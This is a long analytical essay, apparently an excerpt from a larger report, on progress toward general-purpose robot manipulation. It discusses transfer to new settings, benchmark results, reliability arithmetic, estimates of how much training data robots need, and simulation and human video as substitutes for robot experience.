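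A factory can avoid this problem by arranging the work around the robot and keeping that arrangement fixed. In a home, people buy new pans, move the furniture and leave the dishwasher half full. Rivière and Denain therefore consider transfer the main bottleneck. They consider speed less important because a slow robot can work while its owner is out.

Calling manual skill "general" also mostly means that it transfers. But under the strong necessity thesis, a robot can start learning without transfer. It needs a body that can practice on enough different things, and transfer would result from that practice.

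Several companies have tested transfer more directly since February:

- **New places:** Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots completed 56% of attempts, included a comparison. As Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports, a version that hadn't learned from the company's recordings of human behavior completed only 9%. Figure counted an attempt only if the robot finished the whole chore.
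- **New bodies:** Physical Intelligence introduced its model π0.7 in April, in *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although it had seen folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones.
- **New tasks:** Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese article on the model, describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. Generalist itself compares the short demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already.

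The comparison in Figure's trials is the most informative result because it shows how much one change improved transfer. The folding and banana results show that transfer is possible, but not that customers could rely on it. Physical Intelligence's product also suggests that robots still need extra training for most jobs. In October the company opened its latest models to outside developers, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which developers upload their own data and adapt a model to their application.

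### Trials on identical robots

Companies choose their own tasks, so their success rates are hard to compare. In April, Stanford's AI Index put robots' failure rate on household tasks at about 88% (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). Figure's lower failure rate five months later covered only three chores.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot models on 18 real-world tasks, with ten attempts per task. To give every model the same test, the researchers fixed the positions of the arms, cameras and lights, and an evaluator restored the objects to a stored layout before each trial. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials and never completed seven of the tasks. The worst model never succeeded.

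Expert operators who steered the same kinds of arm remotely succeeded every time. They each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, but their success shows that the arms were good enough for all 18 tasks and that the models fell short in controlling them. Brooks's argument about touch may still hold for harder work, but hardware adequate for learning may already exist.

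In a test of 30 models on 42 simulated tasks, the best model averaged 8.8%, while experts averaged 76%. No model exceeded 2% on the tasks that tested whether it could follow open-ended instructions, an area where general language models are strong.

### Language models take the lead

Two months after the RoboDojo team froze its results, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the model briefly led the RoboDojo ranking, ahead of π0.5 and other specialized robot models. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a separate robot controller, but Astra set the gripper's exact positions itself. However, it paused for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most robot work, and it is far too large to run on board a robot.

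*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, ranks language models first and second in the company's index of robot models. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November. On one benchmark with real robots, the leading language model succeeded in only one in ten attempts at the hardest tasks. Each attempt took about three minutes and cost about $12, so each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, counting failed attempts.

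Simulated tests show where these models are still weak. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model practiced a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at fitting a part onto a cart and playing a tune on a toy piano. But across 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

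Another set of simulated tests, in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, compared four general models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with specialized ones. The general models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse than a specialized model at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a general model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

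### Have any of the February grades changed?

Only laundry has a good case for a higher grade under Rivière and Denain's definitions. Two weeks after their assessment, Physical Intelligence described a robot at a working laundry that ran without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). That looks like a pilot deployment, but Rivière and Denain had kept the lower grade even though they knew another company's robots had folded more than 200,000 towels for paying clients, because towels are simple and uniform. A higher grade would depend on whether the new robot can fold the usual mix of clothes. The 92% is also the share of time the robot worked without help, not the share of items it folded well.

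The other grades in the table should probably stay where they are:

- Physical Intelligence's model also packed 165 products an hour in a warehouse, but packing products is a different task from sorting parcels on a conveyor.
- In the RoboDojo trials, π0.5 managed to insert tubes only once in ten attempts, which gives no reason to raise the grade for precise insertion.
- None of the later results comes close to assembling furniture or cooking an unfamiliar recipe.
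- Vulcan already had the highest grade.

So robots have improved a lot within grades but haven't moved up many grades. For example, Li reports that GEN-1, Generalist's previous model, raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, but simple tasks weren't what kept the household grades low.

### How fast the starting point is moving

Estimates of how fast robots are improving depend heavily on the period measured. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues, the best model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks within a year. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

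Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers a much longer period. It finds that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, they would need about 34 years to cover half of the remaining work, which includes much of nursing and general repair.

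Neither rate is a safe forecast. Playground's recent trend covers three months, and much of the rise came from two models released eight days apart. The company suspects that AI developers have started to train their models specifically for robots. If so, part of the jump may be a one-time gain. Anthropic's rate may understate future progress, because it comes from decades when robots had no large pretrained models to build on.

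*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) quotes Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who has also shortened his estimate of when robots will be part of daily life. Three years ago he would have said probably not in his lifetime, and two years ago maybe ten years. He now says five to ten years.

### What reliability does to the date

Even a small error rate is a serious problem in a long task. If a task has n steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, then

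chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

| Success at each step | Task of 20 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

This helps explain why robots can seem stuck for years and then improve suddenly. Suppose each of Figure's chores has 20 steps. To finish 9% of the chores, a robot must succeed at about 89% of the steps, and to finish 56%, it must succeed at about 97%. A gain of eight percentage points per step makes the robot six times as likely to finish a chore.

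The remaining improvement is harder. To finish 90% of these chores, the robot would have to cut its failure rate per step from about 2.9% to about 0.5%. If that rate halves every year, this would take about two and a half years, and finishing 99% of the chores would take about six. If it halves only every two years, the two goals would take about five and twelve years. These halving rates are invented, but under either one, two people who agree on the pace of progress can still disagree by years about T_body because they require different levels of reliability.

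The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its mistakes. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can retry a failed step once with the same chance of success, it completes 99.75% of steps and 95% of 20-step tasks, up from 36% without retries. Being able to recover from mistakes may therefore matter more than making fewer of them. Retrying doesn't help if the robot has broken a glass or burned a meal, or if it keeps making the same mistake.

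How much reliability AGI needs depends on the definition. The Metaculus model car test requires only one success, but a robot that replaces a worker has to keep succeeding. Rachman and colleagues point out that at 99% reliability, a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes. For a robot that only has to learn through its body, most mistakes are harmless and some are useful. The need for high reliability therefore delays AGI much more under the physical-work definition than under a cognitive definition combined with the strong necessity thesis.

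### Five years behind language models

In August 2026, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, Zhang Jianzhong said that foundation models for embodied AI were "at least five years behind" those for language. Zhang runs Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) gives his reasons. Most vision-language-action models have about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while language models reached the hundred-billion level years ago. Many teams train their robot models on a few dozen processors or fewer, and data from the physical world is scarce.

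"Behind" here mostly describes what goes into the models, not what robots can do. The comparison with language models is fair on size, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. But a small model built with today's methods can do much more than one of the same size from 2020, so a gap in size doesn't imply an equal gap in skill. Zhang also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because he concludes that major breakthroughs will require thousands or tens of thousands of processors. At the same conference, Gordon Cheng, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, argued that robots can learn the purpose of a task from watching people, without much data.

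How long robot models will take to catch up depends on how fast they advance as well as how far behind they are. Five years before the conference was August 2021, about 15 months before ChatGPT came out. If robot models were exactly five years behind and advanced at the same pace as language models did, their "ChatGPT moment" would come in November 2027, almost the same date that Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics gives. At half the pace, it would come in early 2029. Zhang's statement is therefore compatible with some of the most optimistic forecasts in the industry, even though it sounds pessimistic.

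Robots could improve faster or slower than language models did. Robot developers can't download their data from the internet as language researchers did, but they can copy methods that those researchers had to invent, and they can use a language model directly. GPT-6 Astra came out ten days after Yicai Global's article and made the gap in model size much less important, though robots remained unreliable.

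Other experts at the conference estimated that large-scale deployment was three to eight years away (2029 to 2034), depending on the application. Unlike the five-year lag, this is a forecast, but of widespread use rather than T_body.

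## How much robot data is needed

Robots have far less data to learn from than chatbots do. The best-known measure of the shortage is Ken Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap". Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. His number rests on an assumption that may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Taken literally, it would mean that no one now alive will see a robot with general manual skill.

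### What a robot learns from

A language model can learn from any passage of text by predicting what comes next, but a robot model usually needs a recording of a task. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a typical training example, which pairs the camera images and the robot's state at one moment, such as its joint angles, with the movement that followed. The model predicts the movement, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded movements. One attempt at folding a towel yields a few minutes of video and the position history of every motor, which supplies many such examples.

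Teleoperation has long been one of the most common ways to make these recordings. A person steers the robot while a computer records its cameras and motors. The data suits the robot well because the robot itself made every movement. But according to The Robot Report, a trade publication, poor depth perception and the lack of touch that Brooks criticizes make operators move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same.

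Collecting robot data is also expensive. *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a guide from the supplier Robotics Center, puts US operators' wages at $20 to $50 an hour and estimates that a $28 wage costs the employer $36 to $40 with benefits, taxes and equipment. The robot station often costs more than $40,000, according to a startup's pitch on the website of the investor Y Combinator. The startup offers an alternative, so it has a reason to stress the expense. If a station lasts three years at 2,000 hours a year, it adds about $7 an hour, which brings the total at that wage to roughly $45 an hour.

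An hour of work produces less than an hour of useful data, but how much less is uncertain. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, reports that a training center in Beijing says more than 95% of its data qualifies. Both claims can be true, because a recording can pass a quality check without teaching a model anything new. If half of the hours are useful, a useful hour costs about $90.

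### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, compares robot data with the time a person would need to read a language model's training data:

reading hours = tokens ÷ (tokens per word × words per minute × 60)

He credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. In A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast from an automation trade group, he gives the result for Qwen, a Chinese model, as about 1.2 billion hours. He doesn't spell out the inputs, but ordinary ones come close. Qwen2.5, probably the version he means, learned from 18 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word and 200 words per minute:

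18 × 10¹² ÷ (1.3 × 200 × 60) ≈ 1.15 × 10⁹ hours

Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours of robot data, which Goldberg counts as one year. By that count, 1.2 billion hours of reading is 120,000 years, or about 100,000. These are years of reading day and night, so the gap in hours is 100,000 × 365 × 24 = 876 million. Someone who read eight hours a day would need 300,000 years.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes a faster reading speed and only "trillions" of tokens, and gets 100 million hours. The result is higher with an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Potter, that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Reading that much at 200 words per minute would take 19 billion hours.

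Reading time is also an odd measure for robots. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* instead counts each camera frame as one useful token, at ten frames per second. At that rate, a robot would need to work continuously for about 6,300 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 2, a 2023 language model. The essay raises this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and unhelpful data. It also notes that a model turns each image into hundreds of tokens, of which the calculation counts only one as useful. If 100 tokens per frame were useful, the 6,300 years would fall to 63.

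### What Goldberg concludes from the gap

Goldberg writes that at the current rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years to arrive, but he means this as a reason to collect data differently. He accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually produce such robots. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says humanoids won't become surgeons or butlers within two, five or even ten years.

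Goldberg's remedy is what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses step-by-step methods from geometry and physics in separate modules that engineers can test and repair. Combined with learned models, these methods can make a robot reliable enough to sell. The robot then collects data as it works, and the data improves its performance and helps it learn related skills. Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, but over four years they have recorded 22 years of data, which helped the company move from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, though Ambi has shown that it can work for at least one kind of job.

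He doesn't claim that AGI needs a body, and he says in the A3 podcast that language models already come up with original ideas. The gap he describes therefore matters for AGI only if AGI must do physical work, or on the separate premise that a mind has to learn from robot experience.

*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), in the same issue of the journal, presents a debate that Goldberg moderated at a robotics conference in Atlanta that May. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes the arguments. Daniela Rus argued that physical models break down outside controlled settings, so robots need experience. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes, though no one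 had programmed it to.

On the other side, Aude Billard argued that real-world data is scarce and the variety of tasks is infinite, so more data without any built-in structure will produce brittle robots. Leslie Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Frank Park wanted to build in principles of motion and force, which researchers can also use to decide what data to collect. Animesh Garg favored a mixture of data and built-in structure, and Tedrake also expects robots to need both, although he thinks the whole job may take decades. If Park and Garg are right, better engineering can close part of the gap without more recordings.

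### Do robots need as much data as language models?

Goldberg believes robots need more data than the larger of the two amounts he compares, though his calculation doesn't show that they need even that much. Text is a single sequence of words, while a robot has to turn video into the position and rotation of each gripper, plus the movements of any fingers and legs. Robot video is also repetitive, since one frame looks much like the next.

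A language model can be useful with far fewer than 18 trillion tokens, however. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion, which would take 19 million hours to read at 200 words per minute, or about 2% of Goldberg's figure. People need even less time to learn manual skills. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours and can usually cook, clean and assemble furniture. Evolution gave people a head start that robots lack, so this isn't a fair target for robots, but it shows that manual skill doesn't inherently require 876 million hours of practice.

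Robots also get a head start from models trained on other data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study led from Tsinghua University, taught a robot to pour water using a vision network that had already learned from ordinary images. The robot scored 0.90 out of 1. When the same network was trained from scratch on the robot data alone, the score was 0.03.

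The brokerage GF Securities estimates that practical robot models need at least 10 million hours of data, just over 1% of Goldberg's figure. Zhang, who reports the estimate, doesn't explain how the brokerage reached it, so it deserves little weight by itself.

### What the scaling experiments found

A better approach is to measure how robots improve as their training data grows. The Tsinghua team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately, then tested the robots in places and on objects absent from the training data.

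The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − score = β × Nᵅ

where N is the number of different places or objects and α is negative. Extra demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon stopped helping, at about 50. With 32 places, a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per place, robots succeeded about 90% of the time on each of four simple tasks. For two of these, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

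Further improvement requires training in many more places. The robot scored about 0.93 at placing a computer mouse on its mat after training in 32 places. Reaching 0.99 would cut the gap to a perfect score about sevenfold, but the team predicts it would take training in 1,191 places, about 37 times as many.

These results allow a rough bottom-up estimate of the data needed. If the afternoon lasted four hours, each demonstration took a collector about 18 seconds. At 50 demonstrations in each of 1,191 places, one task would take about 300 hours, not counting travel. A robot that had to learn 10,000 such tasks separately would need 3 million hours, or 0.3% of Goldberg's figure. If harder tasks took ten times as long, it would need 30 million hours, or about 3%. The number of tasks is a guess, and nobody has tested the prediction for 1,191 places. The estimate could be too high, because it assumes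 learning one task never helps with another.

Generalist AI has tested whether it does help. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model that learned from 270,000 hours of varied activities before the company trained it further on particular tasks. Its error in predicting the next action fell according to another power law:

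L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)ᵅ

where D is the amount of general data, and D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. The exponent matters enormously for any forecast. With an invented α of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data, but with 0.1 it takes about 1,000 times as much. Size mattered too, since models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving while those with 6 or 7 billion continued.

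The Tsinghua team found that prediction error often didn't match how well their robots worked. But Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots, and more general data raised their success rates.

The company's later models needed less robot data for each new task. In April 2026, Generalist reported that GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task and averaged 99% success on simple tasks, up from 64% for GEN-0. A version of GEN-0 with no general training averaged 19%. In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 83% success after five minutes of data per task, and 59% after a single demonstration. Those tasks were short and the success rates were lower than GEN-1's, so the five-minute and one-hour figures aren't directly comparable.

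If each simple task needs one hour of robot data, 10,000 such tasks would need only 10,000 hours, as much as Physical Intelligence had in 2024. However, the general data used to train GEN-1 came from devices worn by people, and this calculation doesn't show whether such recordings can replace robot experience for harder work.

### Computing power is waiting for data

Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models use about 1% of the computing power expected from the trend for frontier models. Scarce data probably explains this gap too. Epoch argues that access to computers isn't the limit, because many of the best robot models come from laboratories that already train much larger models. If these laboratories had more data, they could quickly use up to 100 times as much computing power on it, and robots might improve suddenly.

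The 1% includes the training of any language or vision model inside the robot model. The part of training devoted to robots is much smaller. In a sample of ten models, the largest such part used about 10²³ operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the frontier trend.

Epoch's comparison predates GPT-6 Astra. Because Astra can control a robot directly, all of its training would count as robot training under Epoch's rule, so the overall gap has probably closed, though the gap in training devoted to robots may still be wide.

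### The largest collections

Few companies publish their data, so the table covers only collections with a reported size. Scale AI's figure comes from IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, and Ambi's comes from a talk abstract, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025). Generalist's recordings are among the largest collections that developers use for the same purpose as robot data, though they aren't strictly robot data.

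| Collection | Hours | Date | Source of the data | Share of 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics | Nearly 30,000 delivered to partners | September 2026 | Robots in a training center | 0.003% |
| Scale AI | More than 100,000 | 2025 | Varied real-world robotics data | 0.01% |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | November 2025 | Robots sorting packages at work | 0.02% |
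| Generalist, for GEN-0 | 270,000 | November 2025 | Mostly devices worn by people | 0.03% |
| Generalist, for GEN-1 | More than 500,000 | April 2026 | Devices worn by people | 0.06% |
| All of China, by one industry estimate | About 500,000 | September 2026 | Real-world physical interaction | 0.06% |

The totals are inconsistent, evidently because people disagree about which data counts. GF Securities puts the whole world's data below 500,000 hours, which is less than the estimate for China alone. In August, Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics put the whole industry's data at 100,000 hours, half of what Ambi alone reports.

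China is quickly adding to its supply of robot data. Zhang reports that more than 70 training centers were open by the end of June 2026 and 46 more were planned or under construction. The Beijing center has more than 150 robots and over 30 mock settings, including homes, shops and factories. At a center in Wuhan, 40 trainers produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is about one piece per trainer per minute over an eight-hour shift, so each piece is probably a short movement rather than a complete chore.

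Hours alone are a poor measure of progress, though. The world had more than four million industrial robot arms in 2023. If they all recorded around the clock, they would pass 876 million hours in just over nine days, but most repeat the same movement in the same place. The Tsinghua results suggest that nearly all of that data would be useless for teaching general skills. Ambi's 200,000 hours have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the packages vary but the task and surroundings hardly do.

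### If the true need is smaller

The next table starts from 500,000 hours, roughly the size of the largest collections, and assumes all those hours are useful. The cost is for collecting the full amount by teleoperation at $90 per useful hour.

| True need | Hours | Multiple of 500,000 | Doublings needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Goldberg's figure | 876 million | 1,752 | 10.8 | $79 billion |
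| 10% of it | 87.6 million | 175 | 7.5 | $7.9 billion |
| 1% of it | 8.76 million | 17.5 | 4.1 | $790 million |

At 1%, a single well-funded company could buy the data. The bottom-up estimate of 3 million to 30 million hours and GF Securities' minimum of 10 million hours are both much closer to the 1% row than to the top row. None of these figures is well supported, but they suggest that Goldberg's full figure is more like an upper limit than a likely requirement.

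How much the amount of data needed affects the date depends on how collection grows. At a constant pace, needing 1% of the data would make the wait about 100 times shorter. If the total keeps doubling, it would shorten the wait by fewer than seven doublings, or about seven years if the total doubles every year. At that rate, a forecaster who misjudges the data needed by a factor of 100 could be wrong about the date by only about seven years, provided that robot fleets and budgets can keep growing that fast.

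These totals are for a robot that can do almost any manual job, so they affect T_body most if the definition of AGI covers a broad range of physical work. Assembling the Metaculus model car requires far less data, because developers could record many demonstrations of that one task. Under the strong necessity thesis, a machine gathers experience as it learns, so it can start before the full amount has been collected. A data shortage would therefore lengthen L rather than delay T_body.

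## Whether simulation and human video can replace robot experience

Robot developers have three substitutes for real practice: a physics simulator, video of people at work, and a model that has learned from video how the world behaves. The robot software company Skild AI argues in *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* that a true robot foundation model needs trillions of examples, far more than real robots can supply in the near future. If the substitutes work, T_body could come much sooner, and on the weak necessity thesis, robots could become unnecessary.

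### Practice in a physics simulator

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move under gravity, friction and the force of motors. A developer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and no hardware breaks when they fall. The robots learn by trial and error, earning a reward for walking forward, for example.

No simulator matches reality exactly, so a robot that has practiced on one perfectly regular floor may slip on a real one. Sim-to-real transfer, the use on a real robot of a skill learned in simulation, therefore often relies on randomized training. The developer gives each simulated robot a slightly different weight, motor strength, reaction delay and floor, and shoves it at random moments. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

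average of R(π, ξ) over all the variations ξ

Here ξ is one set of physical conditions and R is the reward the policy earns under them. The real robot's conditions are just one more variation if they lie within the range the policy was trained on.

Training in simulation works well for walking because the manufacturer knows the robot's weight and joints, the feet touch the ground in only a few places, and the next step can correct a bad one. It also works for more athletic movements. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas learned a trick soccer kick from recordings of a person's movements, which engineers adapted to its body before it practiced in simulation. Tech Times' *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026) reports that Atlas got a year's worth of practice in 24 hours and then performed the kick on a real pitch.

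Handling objects is harder to simulate. Whether a cup slips depends on tiny changes in the shape of the fingertip, and a plug that is a millimeter off won't go in. Cloth can fold in countless ways, and a liquid can splash and split. Randomizing the conditions doesn't help if the simulator leaves out the effect that matters. For example, a robot that practices on a thousand stiff sheets, each with different friction, won't learn how a shirt crumples.

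Simulators are getting better at modelling objects that bend or deform. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an Nvidia blog post, describes a simulator that now models cables, cloth and the way a strawberry deforms in a robot's grip. One company has used it to train an arm to swap Ethernet cables. The post gives no success rate for the arm, so it is better evidence that developers can now attempt such tasks in simulation than that the skills transfer reliably to real robots.

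### Skild's 140 years of soccer

*Physical Self-Play* (Skild AI, September 2026) reports that the robot model S1 played 140 simulated years of soccer against recent versions of itself. In the first few simulated months, it could barely walk. It later learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, although the only reward at this stage was for scoring. Skild then transferred the policy to a real humanoid, which played a match.

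If the 140 years are continuous play, they total more than 1.2 million hours, over twice as much as the largest collections of robot data. But before S1 learned soccer, it had already trained on human videos, recordings from gloves, simulation and teleoperation. Before the matches it also practiced dribbling and kicking in separate drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow, as Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) explains. Skild hasn't yet published how it transferred the policy to the real robot or shown that self-play improves S1 at commercial tasks.

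Skild argues that models trained on human data can't exceed human ability, while models trained through self-play can. That is plausible for soccer, where a program can count goals and the opponent improves along with the player. Cleaning a kitchen has no opponent, and someone has to define "clean" for the simulator. Soccer also involves little of the fine contact that simulators get wrong. The result is strong evidence that simulation can teach balance, movement and tactics together, but little evidence about whether it can teach skilled use of the hands.

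### Turning video of people into robot data

Video of people shows real cloth, liquids and clutter, but it doesn't contain any robot commands. Developers get around this by tracking the hands. In *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project that trained a robot model on 50,000 hours of egocentric video, each moment becomes 16 numbers, eight for each hand:

- three for the position of the wrist;
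- four for its orientation;
- one for how far the hand is open.

The last number comes from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

openness = (d − d_closed) ÷ (d_open − d_closed)

The researchers limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a closed hand measures 2 cm and an open one 12 cm, a distance of 7 cm gives 0.5, and a robot would half open its gripper. The researchers also measure the wrist's position relative to the camera, so that the labels match what the video shows.

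These labels can make video much more useful for training, at least for the kind of model Ma and colleagues tested. They trained two versions on the same 1,000 hours of video. One only predicted the video, while the other also predicted the hand movements for about half of it. The team then trained both on robot demonstrations and tested them in simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds. The first succeeded 13% of the time and the second 35%. The experiment doesn't test LeCun's designs, which learn from video in a different way.

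Hand tracking still misses force and touch, so a hand crushing an egg can look almost the same on camera as one holding it gently. Reducing the hand to one number for how open it is also discards most of what the fingers do. The video contains nothing about the robot's limits, such as how far its wrist turns or how much its motors can lift. *EgoWAM* (2026) reports that when developers train one policy on both human and robot data, success depends on matching the two closely in viewpoint, speed and joint movement.

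*EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a wearable system meant to record what the camera misses, capturing touch, finger movements and whole-body motion along with video. It has produced 100 hours of data so far, or 0.2% of the Open-HumanWAM collection, and the team has tried the movements on humanoids only in simulation.

### How much human video helps

Ma and colleagues measured the benefit with RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They trained models on different amounts of human video, then gave each one 50 robot demonstrations per task, all recorded in tidy scenes that never changed. In those same scenes, human video made almost no difference, and success stayed between 87% and 89%. It helped much more when the scenes changed:

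| Human video | New backgrounds and table surfaces | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the hours of video. In the right-hand column, each tenfold increase added about eight percentage points. At that rate, reaching 90% would take nearly a million times as much video, or more than 40 billion hours. Nobody will collect that much, so further progress also has to come from better methods and more varied data. Success rose faster when the team added tasks and places along with hours than when it added only hours.

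Other changes did help. The finished model, HumanWAM-Vanilla, used the same 50,000 hours but added wrist cameras and trained for longer on the robot demonstrations. It succeeded 92.1% of the time in the tidy scenes and 68.9% in the fully randomized ones. A second model learned from robot data as well as human video, and people could show it a picture of the desired result. It reached 84.6% in the randomized scenes, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the robot data from that of the new design.

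Human video also raised a real robot's average success rate from 57.5% to 87.5% in stacking paper cups, folding towels, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk. When the tablecloth or lighting was changed, the robot succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts without human video and 27 of 40 with it. Each task had only ten attempts per condition, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

An hour of human video can even be more useful than an hour of robot data. The team compared models that had first trained on equal amounts of one or the other. Robot data was slightly better in changed scenes at 100 hours, but human video was better from 500 hours upwards. A model trained on 1,000 hours of human video also beat one trained on 5,000 hours of robot data, probably because people had filmed a wider range of places and tasks than the robots had worked in. This counts against Brooks's view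 that companies are collecting the wrong data, at least for simple tasks, though none of the tasks needed touch as much as lighting a match does.

Human video reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed for good results, but some were still necessary. In scenes with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task did better than one trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video. Without any demonstrations of the task, success was much lower. Across 20 real tasks, a model trained on 14,600 hours of general robot data succeeded 20% of the time, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this only to 30.5%.

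### Nvidia's million hours

Nvidia is investing in human video on a much larger scale. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that the company's Human-1M collection contains one million hours of egocentric video with head and hand tracking. In November 2026, Nvidia made 100,000 hours public and kept the rest private.

That month Nvidia also introduced GR00T 2, a world-action model. According to Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), a Chinese article on the release, Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. Nvidia used 20,854 hours of human video for an earlier version, GR00T N1.7.

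In one comparison, more human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. The model also learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it from human examples, with no robot demonstrations of that task, and succeeded 65% of the time. However, it still needed general movement data from the robot's own body first.

On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations. According to Docca, it succeeded 71% of the time after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. Huxiu reports that the five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total. Nvidia chose the tasks, so the figures don't show how the model would do in an unfamiliar home. But they suggest that once a robot has broad training, mostly from human video, a new task may need only minutes of robot data.

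The supply of human video is unlikely to be the limit, because people can record it anywhere without waiting for more robots. Lightwheel, another company, has released about 100,000 hours of egocentric video. *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) notes that such video is cheap to collect and covers a wide range of tasks. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film physical work and says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

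### Practice inside a learned world model

A robot can act in a simulator, but the physics is simplified. Human video shows real physics, but the robot can't affect what happens in it. A world model that learns from video could in principle offer both real physics and the ability to act, because it predicts what a robot would see after each action.

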